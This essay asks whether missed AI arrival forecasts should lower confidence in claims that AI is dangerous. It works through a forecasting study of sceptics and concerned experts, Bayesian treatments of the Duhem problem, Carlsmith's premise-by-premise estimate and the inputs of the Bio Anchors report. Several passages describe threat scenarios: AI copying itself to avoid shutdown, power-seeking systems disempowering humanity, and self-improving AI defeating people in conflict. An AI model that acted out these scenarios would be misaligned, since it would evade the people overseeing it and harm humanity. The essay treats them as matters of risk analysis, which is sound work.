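If dates and danger were closely linked, people who disagree about the danger should also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI danger and people sceptical of it provides some evidence on this.

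The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

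At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

Yet both sides expected powerful AI this century, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than 150, so their disagreement was about q in the earlier arithmetic, not p.

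They did disagree about the timing of a later milestone, when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of harm over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. So some of the sceptics' calm about this century may come from expecting the most powerful systems much later. It is hard to tell how much, because the thousand-year figures also covered outcomes short of extinction or collapse, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable.

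The participants also forecast 33 nearer events, most of them due to be settled by 2030, and estimated how each would change their view of the danger. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measured how much learning the answer to each question could be expected to change a person's risk estimate. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, she will raise her risk estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. For the concerned group, that would have been one of the more informative questions.

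Questions about ordinary progress were much less informative. The median person on either side would have learned little from finding out whether AI could write academic articles and popular apps on its own, or whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If nobody had found this by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously.

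This also helps answer the complaint that a danger claim can never be refuted if missed dates don't count against it. Years of progress without the predicted dangerous abilities would count against the claim, and so would capable systems that stayed under control.

The result is limited because participants were predicting how they would react to events, and they may react differently when the events happen. The sceptics' estimates also started so low that they could not consistently think a large increase was likely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%. Since 2100 was 77 years away, nothing that happened by 2030 could have given either side much evidence.

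### What extra time changes

A delay weakens the urgency claim because it leaves more time to prepare. Whether the extra time matters much depends on how long preparation takes. Someone who in January 2026 moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 gained seven years. If adequate safeguards take five years to develop, only the later date leaves enough time. If they take twenty, neither date does, which is how Toner can find timelines lengthening and still think the work is urgent.

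Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this comparison. They argue that nobody may know the date until it is too late for governments to do anything, so people have to act without knowing it. They add that forecasts can change fast, noting that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty. But how much people give up by acting still depends on the date, because they would lose far more by stopping AI development for forty years than for four.

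Extra time may also change q, the chance of catastrophe once dangerous AI exists. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) lists a risk of 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 16% if it arrives between 2040 and 2059, and 15% if it arrives later in the century. Nobody can check these figures yet. Forecasters may also think that AGI will arrive late only if governments have restricted it, in which case the lower risk could come from the restrictions rather than the extra years. But if such forecasts are even roughly right, q is at least somewhat lower if AGI arrives after the 2030s.

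More time makes AI safer only if researchers use it to learn how to control AI, or governments use it to make and enforce rules. In the adversarial collaboration, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the danger, and three of them gave as a reason that policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Kokotajlo's complaint about policy matters here because a delay may do very little to make AI safer if governments become less willing to regulate it in the meantime.

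A delay can also change who builds the dangerous systems. By 2035, a careful company that leads today may have fallen behind one that cares less about safety, or governments may have taken over the work. Such changes could raise or lower the risk, and the length of the delay doesn't determine which.

### Arguments that depend on speed

Some arguments that AI is dangerous depend on how fast it progresses, so for these arguments dates and danger are not separate questions. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares a gradual take-off with a sudden one. If progress is gradual, people don't have to get everything right in advance, although competition between companies and governments will make the process hard to control. If it is sudden, there will be little warning, and researchers will need a complete method for controlling the AI before they can test one. The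 argument that AI is dangerous because nobody will get a second try depends on a sudden take-off, so evidence of slow progress weakens it.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration also differed over speed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid human extinction seemed unlikely to them. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct as a result, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

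Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, relies on the rapid self-improvement claim. Mother Jones quotes her as expecting that AI systems that had improved themselves in a feedback loop could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily defeat humanity in a conflict. If AI can't speed up its own development that much, this route to disaster becomes less likely.

But a missed arrival date is not in itself evidence about what happens after AI arrives. Alexander writes that in a sudden take-off, the conventional view would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away, so a long and disappointing wait could end in a jump. The take-off will probably be slower if the forecast failed because each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, but there is little reason to expect this if it failed because a few data centres opened late.

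## The view that only a shared error carries over

A third view falls between counting every missed timeline against claims about AI danger and counting none. On this view, a miss should lower confidence in a danger claim only to the extent that the claim depends on the error that caused the miss.

"Supports" means that the mistaken assumption, or the habit of judgement behind it, is one of the reasons for believing the claim. Suppose a forecaster expected new chip factories to open two years before they did. That mistake is no reason to doubt the loss-of-control claim, but anyone who based the urgency claim on the forecaster's date should now be less sure of the urgency claim.

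Usually several causes are possible and nobody knows which one was at work. If D is the danger claim and each c is a possible cause of the miss, then

P(D | miss) = Σ P(c | miss) × P(D | c and miss)

For each possible cause of the miss, a person would have some level of confidence in the danger claim if they knew that cause was the real one. Their confidence after the miss is the average of these levels, weighted by how likely each cause now looks. If none of the possible causes bears on danger, their confidence stays the same. If the most likely cause is a habit that also led the forecaster to believe the danger claim, their confidence falls. So the main difficulty is working out how likely each cause is.

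### The Duhem problem

Early in the twentieth century the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a theory alone. To derive a prediction from it, a scientist has to add other assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is disturbing the result. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses used to derive it is false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. The philosopher W. V. Quine later wrote that hypotheses are tested against observation "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) quotes in a paper on how people divide the blame for a failed prediction.

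When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, for example, they kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They then found Neptune. Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can therefore lead to a discovery, though Gershman also notes that people can protect almost any theory this way.

A timeline depends on several assumptions, and a missed date shows only that at least one of them was wrong.

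Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, calculate how to divide the blame. The philosopher Jon Dorling did this in 1979 for an episode in astronomy, and simplified the arithmetic in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The French mathematician Laplace had used Newton's theory to explain why the moon seemed to be slowly speeding up. His answer matched the observations, which scientists regarded as a triumph for Newton. The English astronomer John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and after the correction the theory no longer matched the observations. They now counted against Newton, but scientists were hardly troubled, because they blamed an auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too weak to change the Earth's rotation and so distort the measurement.

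Dorling argued that this was rational, though it looks like dogmatism. He guessed that a typical scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the auxiliary 60%. If both were true, the observed result could not have occurred. He also estimated that only about 2% of the probability scientists gave to rival theories went to ones that could explain the result without some outside disturbance.

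If Newton's theory was true, the result required the auxiliary to be false, which had a probability of 0.4. If his theory was false, the result could come about in the same way, or the auxiliary could be true and one of the few successful rivals correct, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412. (A factor for how precisely the result had to match cancels out.) Because the two numbers are nearly equal, the result barely changes the probability of Newton's theory, which falls from 90% to 89.7%, while the probability of the auxiliary falls from 60% to 0.3%.

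The auxiliary lost far more probability than the theory even when it started as the more probable of the two. When Dorling swapped the figures, giving the theory 60% and the auxiliary 90%, the theory fell only to 56% and the auxiliary fell to 6.7%. The theory held up because its rivals were no better at predicting the result. He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. Rival theories had predicted the opposite, so when living standards rose, Marx's theory lost a great deal of credibility, whatever auxiliary his followers blamed.

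Missed AI dates are usually more like Marx's prediction than the moon example, because sceptics did predict that the date would pass. In an invented example, the theory is that larger versions of current AI systems will be able to do most human work, and the auxiliary is a growth rate for computing power. Their probabilities again start at 90% and 60%, but this time the date was certain to pass if the theory was false. After the miss, the theory falls to 78% and the growth rate to 13%. The growth rate still falls much further, but the theory loses 12 percentage points, whereas Newton's lost less than half a point. Any danger claim that depends on the theory also becomes less credible.

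### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), objected that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the blame can't be divided at all. His alternative isolates one effect of the evidence, which is that it shows the bundle to be false. If h is the theory and a is the auxiliary, the new probability of h is

P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

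The numerator is the probability that the theory is true and the auxiliary false, since that is the only way the theory can be true if the bundle is false. Dividing by the probability that the bundle is false makes the probabilities of the remaining possibilities add up to one.

Under this formula, a theory loses more probability when people were very sure of the auxiliary, and less when they were very sure of the theory. If the theory starts at 60% and the auxiliary at 90%, and the two are independent, the theory drops to 13%. Dorling got 56% from the same starting figures. A forecaster could therefore lose most of their confidence in a theory or very little, depending on the method.

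The difference arises because the formula is accurate only under two conditions. First, the bundle must rule out what happened. Second, what happened must be as likely if the theory is false as it is if the theory is true and the auxiliary is false. The second condition fails in the moon case, because most of Newton's rivals couldn't explain the result either. It holds in the invented AI example, and both methods give 78%.

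*Bayesian confirmation and auxiliary hypotheses revisited* (Fitelson and Waterman, 2005) argued that the idealisation behind the formula is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. This objection is serious for AI timelines because people usually learn more than that the date has passed. If AI systems kept improving on every test but companies had fewer chips than the forecaster expected, the assumed growth rate is more likely to be wrong than the theory. If the chips arrived on time but the systems stopped improving, the theory is more likely to be wrong. The formula leaves out this extra evidence, which is often the best guide to the cause. It also doesn't strictly apply to a forecaster who gave the date a probability of 70%, since that forecast allowed for a miss.

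*The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Dorling's method with Strevens's and prefers Dorling's. His method seems better for timelines whenever anyone can say what rival views predicted. Strevens's formula is still useful as a first estimate for someone who knows only that a forecast failed.

Dorling assumed that the theory and the auxiliary were independent at the start, so learning about one would reveal nothing about the other. That is reasonable for gravity and tidal friction, but less so for a timeline, since one person chose all the assumptions and may have erred in the same direction each time.

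### When the forecaster may be the problem

A hypothetical reader takes a forecaster's warnings about AI seriously but thinks there is a 30% chance that the forecaster habitually overestimates AI. A forecaster with this habit would have an 80% chance of missing a date like this one, and a forecaster without it would have a 40% chance. The reader would give the danger claim a 10% probability if the forecaster has the habit and 30% if not, so before the miss their confidence in the claim is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%.

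Before the date passed, the probability of a miss was 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The habit accounts for 0.24 of that, so after the miss the reader puts the chance of a habit at 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%, and their confidence in the danger claim falls to about 21%.

Next the reader learns that the forecaster had used a wrong figure for chip production. Suppose that habitual overestimators and other forecasters make this error equally often, that it makes a miss equally likely for both, and that chip production has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The miss is then no evidence about the forecaster's judgement. The chance that the forecaster habitually overestimates returns to 30%, and confidence in the danger claim to 24%.

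But overestimators may be more likely to choose a high figure for chip production, in which case finding that error is some evidence of the habit. If they make the error with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.4, the chance of the habit is 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%, and confidence returns only to about 22%.

An investigation can also raise the chance that the forecaster habitually overestimates. Suppose that everyone has a 30% chance of making the chip error, and that it always causes a miss. Without that error, overestimators miss with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.1. If the reader checks the figure for chip production and finds that it was right, the chip error can't explain the miss, and the chance that the forecaster is an overestimator rises to 68%.

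| What the reader knows | Chance of the habit | Confidence in the danger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 24% |
| The date passed | 46% | 21% |
| It passed because of an input error that both kinds of forecaster make equally often | 30% | 24% |
| It passed because of an input error that overestimators make more often | 39% | 22% |
| It passed, and the forecaster had not made the chip error | 68% | 16% |

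The 21% is an average of what the reader might believe after investigating. In the version where everyone is equally prone to the chip error, that error causes 58% of misses, and finding it leaves the reader at 24%. The other 42% of misses leave the reader at 16%. A reader who plans to restore their confidence if they find an innocent cause must also be ready to lower it if they look for one and find none.

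Repeated misses count for more, but only if they are independent. Two independent misses would lower the reader's confidence to about 17%. If both forecasts used the same wrong growth rate, the second miss adds little. No number of misses would push the reader's confidence below 10%, because it would be 10% even if the reader were certain of the habit.

That lower limit depends on the reader's reasons for believing the danger claim. A reader who has only the forecaster's word might put it close to zero. A reader who has checked the argument themselves might give the claim 22% if the forecaster has the habit and 25% if not, and the miss would lower their estimate by only half a percentage point.

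The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic whose predicted date turns out to be too late. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the sceptic habitually underestimates AI, and would give the danger claim a 40% probability if so and 20% if not. If habitual underestimators are again twice as likely as others to miss in this way, the miss raises the reader's confidence in the danger claim from 26% to 29%.

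### Carlsmith's estimate

These examples treat the danger claim as a single number. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of the six premises of his argument and multiplied them to get his total, so we can see where a mistake about timing enters. The last two columns show the effect of halving the probability of the timing premise, or of reducing all six by a fifth.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Timing halved | All cut by a fifth |
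|---|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 32.5% | 52% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm | 65% | 65% | 52% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 40% | 32% |
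| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| All six | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The 65% is essentially a timeline. Carlsmith based it on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, where he worked. One source was Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, whose model put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by 2070. He also cited a 2017 survey of experts, though he thought its exact numbers deserved little weight because the answers were so inconsistent. If someone finds a serious mistake in Bio Anchors, this is the premise that would need to change.

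His reasons for the other figures have little to do with dates. He chose 80% because he thinks AI systems that plan and understand their situation will be useful, though collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. For the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to come first and considers whether people will respond to them well enough. He puts the fifth at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humanity losing control altogether. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* similarly lists timelines as a precondition, separate from its claims about misaligned goals and power-seeking.

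If a missed date convinces a reader that such systems are only half as likely by 2070 as Carlsmith thought, the total falls to about 2.6%. It returns to 5.1% if the reader moves the end date to whichever later year brings the timing premise back to 65% and keeps the other premises the same. If such systems were certain to become possible, the total would be 7.9%. Carlsmith says that later dates would raise his numbers. He also says that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for, so a long delay might lower the probability of the third premise and cancel some of that rise.

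A habit of overestimating could lower the total more. If the reader cuts every figure by a fifth, the total falls to about 1.3%, although no premise loses more than 19 percentage points. Even if the window were long enough to make the systems certain to arrive, the total would only recover to 2.6%, because the other five premises would still be lower.

Lowering every premise by a fifth assumes that the habit inflates them all, but some habits wouldn't. A person who expects too much of engineers will expect powerful AI too soon, but will probably also expect engineers to make it safe too easily. Correcting for that habit lowers the first premise and raises the third. If each changes by a fifth, the total is 4.9%, almost where it started. A taste for dramatic predictions, by contrast, could inflate both the timing and the danger. So the reader needs to know what the forecaster overestimates,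 since "overestimates AI" could describe either habit.

The size of the loss also depends on the number of premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Taking a fifth off each leaves 2.3%, compared with 1.3% for the six-premise version, even though the habit being corrected is the same. Estimating how much the habit would inflate the final figure is therefore safer than applying the same discount to every premise.

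Some readers suspected that the estimate itself was too low. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a middling probability, and gets an overall probability that is too low. The commenter also suspected that people in the effective altruism community had a record of publicly understating both AI risk and the chance of large effects from AI soon, which is the opposite of what sceptics usually allege. Another reader objected, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that the argument starts from how catastrophe could happen rather than from how the world could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and thought this might bias people towards low estimates.

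Carlsmith answers the worry about multiplying premises by saying that using very few can hide how many things have to go wrong. He agrees that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if a system that falls short of his definition seeks power anyway, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. Some of these cases don't need the timing premise. If they contribute two points and a missed date doesn't affect them, halving the probability of the timing premise lowers the total from about 7.1% to 4.6%, a loss of about a third rather than a half.

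These figures are imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The difference between 5.1% and 2.6% is well within that range. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which doubts a longer wait would remove.

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new premise-by-premise figures in the report. Earlier AI arrival can't explain the whole increase. With the first premise at 100% and the other five unchanged, the total is 7.9%, and adding two points for other routes still leaves it just short of 10%. He must also have become more worried about something besides timing, whether one of the later premises or the routes outside them. Showing that his new timeline was too short would therefore have answered only part of his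 reason for concern.

### Questions to ask about a miss

Anyone deciding what a missed date implies about danger can work through four questions.

1. **Which premise failed?** With a published model, people can compare its inputs with what happened. Musk's answer of "Next year" contains no premises to check, so the reader can only average over the possible causes.
2. **Does the danger claim use that premise?** The answer can differ from one claim to another, as with R&D uplift, which matters to the rapid self-improvement claim but not to the misuse claim.
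3. **In which direction does the error push?** Some mistakes make danger more likely. If a date passed because developers could not get their systems to do what they intended, the reader should lower Carlsmith's first premise but may have to raise his third.
4. **Was the error a sign of habit?** It probably was if the forecaster's other mistakes lean the same way, especially on unrelated subjects, and probably wasn't if forecasters of every persuasion made the same one.

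## Errors about computing power and how efficiently it is used

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report for Open Philanthropy set out nearly every input, so other people can check which ones were wrong. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with a median date of about 2050. No such system exists yet, so the forecast was too late only if the many people who now expect one much sooner are right. Cotra joined them in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

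### How the calculation worked

Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative system. She measured computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

Cotra mainly used the human brain to guess how many operations a transformative system would need with the algorithms of 2020. Alexander goes through her reasoning in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra allowed an AI system ten times as many, because she judged engineered systems somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. A neural network of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Extrapolating from smaller networks, she concluded that training would take about H × 10³⁰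 operations.

H is the horizon, the number of seconds it takes to find out whether a change has made the system better or worse at its task. For a slot machine, Alexander suggests, it is about a second, and for starting a company it might be ten years. Cotra didn't know which was closer to what transformative AI would need, so she used short, medium and long horizons. She also considered three other biological comparisons, or anchors. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives these central values:

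| Anchor | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Everything that nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ |

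Cotra gave the three brain-sized networks a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the human lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

She then estimated what developers could afford:

- A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. The price would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold.
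- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor.

On these assumptions, a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2040. Someone might spend $180 billion on a training run, which would buy 4.6 × 10³⁰ operations. If efficiency had doubled every two and a half years since 2020, those operations would achieve as much as about 1.2 × 10³³ operations in 2020. That would be enough for the genome anchor, but only 1/25 of what the brain-sized network with a medium horizon would need.

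Combining all the anchors, Cotra got an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, thought people were reading too much into the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest date to expect transformative AI. An earlier arrival by some cleverer route wouldn't refute the calculation. But Cotra thought unforeseen obstacles could delay the brute-force route, and she treated the result as a central estimate. If current forecasts are right, that estimate was badly off, because it gave less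 than a 10% chance of transformative AI by their median date.

### Alexander's diagnosis

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that Cotra got the hard parts right but one input badly wrong. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on a related model, which Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson reused much of Bio Anchors and added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared Davidson's inputs with more recent data from Epoch AI, and Alexander thinks most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra too.

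Alexander says both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, though they ignored changes in the length of training runs. They went wrong on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to rise by 30% a year. It rose by 200% a year, tripling annually. By his account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold because developers had 3.6 times as much computing power each year and used it three times as efficiently.

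Cotra based her efficiency figure mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each system needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one but could not yet test improvements on a transformative system.

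Alexander says later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the task. It is slow on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements, and faster at the frontier. So the input was wrong because of an error in method, the choice of a poor proxy. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

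Alexander puts the gap to be crossed at twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase in effective compute. For a gap that size, the formula for the wait gives very different dates at different growth rates:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth gives 2042, which is earlier than Cotra forecast. For the years after 2025, she expected spending to grow 1.41-fold a year, operations per dollar 1.32-fold, and efficiency between 1.26-fold and 1.41-fold, which multiply to about 2.5-fold. She expected a burst of spending before 2025, so an average that includes those years would be higher. But for most of the period her forecast covers, her rates were further from the observed growth than Alexander's comparison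 suggests.

Algorithms explain only part of the miss. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and Cotra's other rates after 2025 stay the same, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year and the date is 2036. The other four years come from computing power, which she expected to grow 1.9-fold a year after 2025, while Alexander reports 3.6-fold growth.

He adds that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, "which matches the current vibes". But that recalculation changed two things. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. That change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average over scenarios, including some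 in which growth slows. So the computation requirement, which nobody can check, mattered at least as much in Davidson's model as the growth rates did.

Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet for trying other inputs. When Alexander used it in 2022, he changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had made algorithms improve faster, but he had also slowed the fall in prices and cut the spending limit to a tenth, so the changes partly cancelled out. He would have learned more by changing one input at a time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the weak point before the current boom was far along, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. He expected faster algorithmic progress and said the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs.

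### Other explanations of the miss

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, and so works out when ships will be as big as the moon. If the brain's computation has as little to do with AI as the moon's diameter has to do with spaceflight, averaging several biological anchors doesn't improve the forecast.

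Alexander replies that no such new approach has appeared, and that AI has improved fairly predictably as effective compute has grown. He also says that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. That means the extreme anchors did little harm, but the remaining one could still be wrong. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't confirm it either, because so far that date matches only other people's forecasts.

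He does think Yudkowsky had a good reason to expect an earlier date. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, and if existing methods worked sooner, the date would be earlier anyway. So far the second possibility looks more likely, so Yudkowsky may be right about the date but not about the new approach.

Another explanation is that Bio Anchors left out a kind of computation that produced much of the recent progress. Cotra's model counts the computation developers use to train a system. Since about 2024 they have also improved results by letting a system compute for longer before it answers, which researchers call test-time compute. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

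Alexander sees a bend in the trend around 2024 but thinks it is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. One reason to agree is that a developer pays for training once but for test-time compute with every answer, and for long tasks the bill can exceed a human's wages. But an improvement worth a few years of training growth would still matter to a forecaster choosing between 2032 and 2036.

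The last explanation is that the date people expected influenced the choice of inputs. In 2022 Alexander was nervous that most of the inputs were close to guesses, and the anchors differed by up to seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six put the date within twenty years of 2050. Metaculus forecasters had the same median as Cotra's report, 2052, though some may have read it. An earlier survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062. Someone who finds 2050 reasonable may stop checking inputs that produce it and keep adjusting inputs that don't, without intending to deceive anyone.

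Cotra adjusted the AlexNet figure by judgement, which pushed the date later by only six years. With the unadjusted rate, effective compute would grow about 3.1-fold a year and the trillionfold gap would close in 2044 rather than 2050. Most of the error was already in the published data, and she knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically. Her date was also not especially cautious compared with those from other models. In a comparison by Epoch AI, another model had a median of 2064 and three had medians later than 2100. Pressure to give a respectable answer may have played some part, but a bad proxy explains more of the error.

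### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold annual gain in efficiency is uncertain. Developers keep many of their methods secret, and chip specifications don't show the gain, so researchers have to infer it by comparing how much computation systems from different years needed for the same result.

Such comparisons can mislead. If the companies with the most computing power in any given year also have the best algorithms, their systems will do well for both reasons. A statistical model may then attribute the whole advantage to computing power and underestimate how much the algorithms contributed. It may overestimate that contribution if companies with less computing power have the better algorithms. In simulations, the estimate can be wrong by as much as a factor of four.

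There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Effective compute treats every algorithmic improvement as a multiplier on computing power, but some improvements may help large systems much more than small ones, or help with programming but not image recognition. The rate would then depend on the task and the size of the system, as it did with AlexNet.

If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency triples each year, the trillionfold gap takes about 12 years to cross. It takes 15 years if efficiency grows at the AlexNet rate of about 1.7-fold a year, and 18 at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold. The choice of efficiency rate therefore changes the estimate by up to six years, even when the size of the gap is held fixed.

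Growth in computing power may not stay at 3.6-fold either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Companies can enlarge their biggest training runs faster than that only temporarily, by giving them a larger share of the chips or running them for longer. A forecaster who corrects Bio Anchors by assuming that recent growth will continue could therefore predict a date that is too early.

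### AI 2027's compute predictions

The AI Futures Project made much shorter-range forecasts of computing power in its AI 2027 scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that growth in computing power had mostly kept pace with the scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but the group was very unsure because companies disclose so little.

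The group graded 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. When it weighted every prediction equally, AI was progressing at an average of 75% of the scenario's pace. When it weighted each category equally, which reduced computing power's share of the score from nearly half, the figure was about 65%. The group prefers the lower figure because it is most uncertain about how capable a system a given amount of computation will produce.

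AI 2027 was therefore about right on computing power but too fast overall. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the take-off from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power for training and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, and allowing for this moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

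### Danger claims that depend on computing power

Anyone who relied on Bio Anchors to judge whether there was time to prepare has to change their mind about the urgency claim. If they thought in 2020 that preparation would take 20 years, a date of 2050 would have left ten years to spare, but 2032 is eight years too soon. There may also be little time between the first large effects of AI and the most dangerous systems. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become far more capable than humans within another year.

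Alexander criticises people who saw that Bio Anchors might be wrong and concluded that they had no need to worry. A model can be wrong in either direction, and this one's timeline seems to have been too long.

The misuse claim depends on how many people can afford a dangerous system. Suppose that training one costs $100 million today and that the price of computation falls as Cotra assumed. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 30% a year, repeating the training in five years would cost about $7 million. If efficiency triples every year, it would cost about $100,000, which far more people could afford. The cost may fall by less than this, because the rapid progress Alexander describes is at the frontier, and efficiency may improve more slowly on tasks AI can already do. Even so, anyone who underestimates algorithmic progress will generally also underestimate how quickly dangerous abilities will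 spread.

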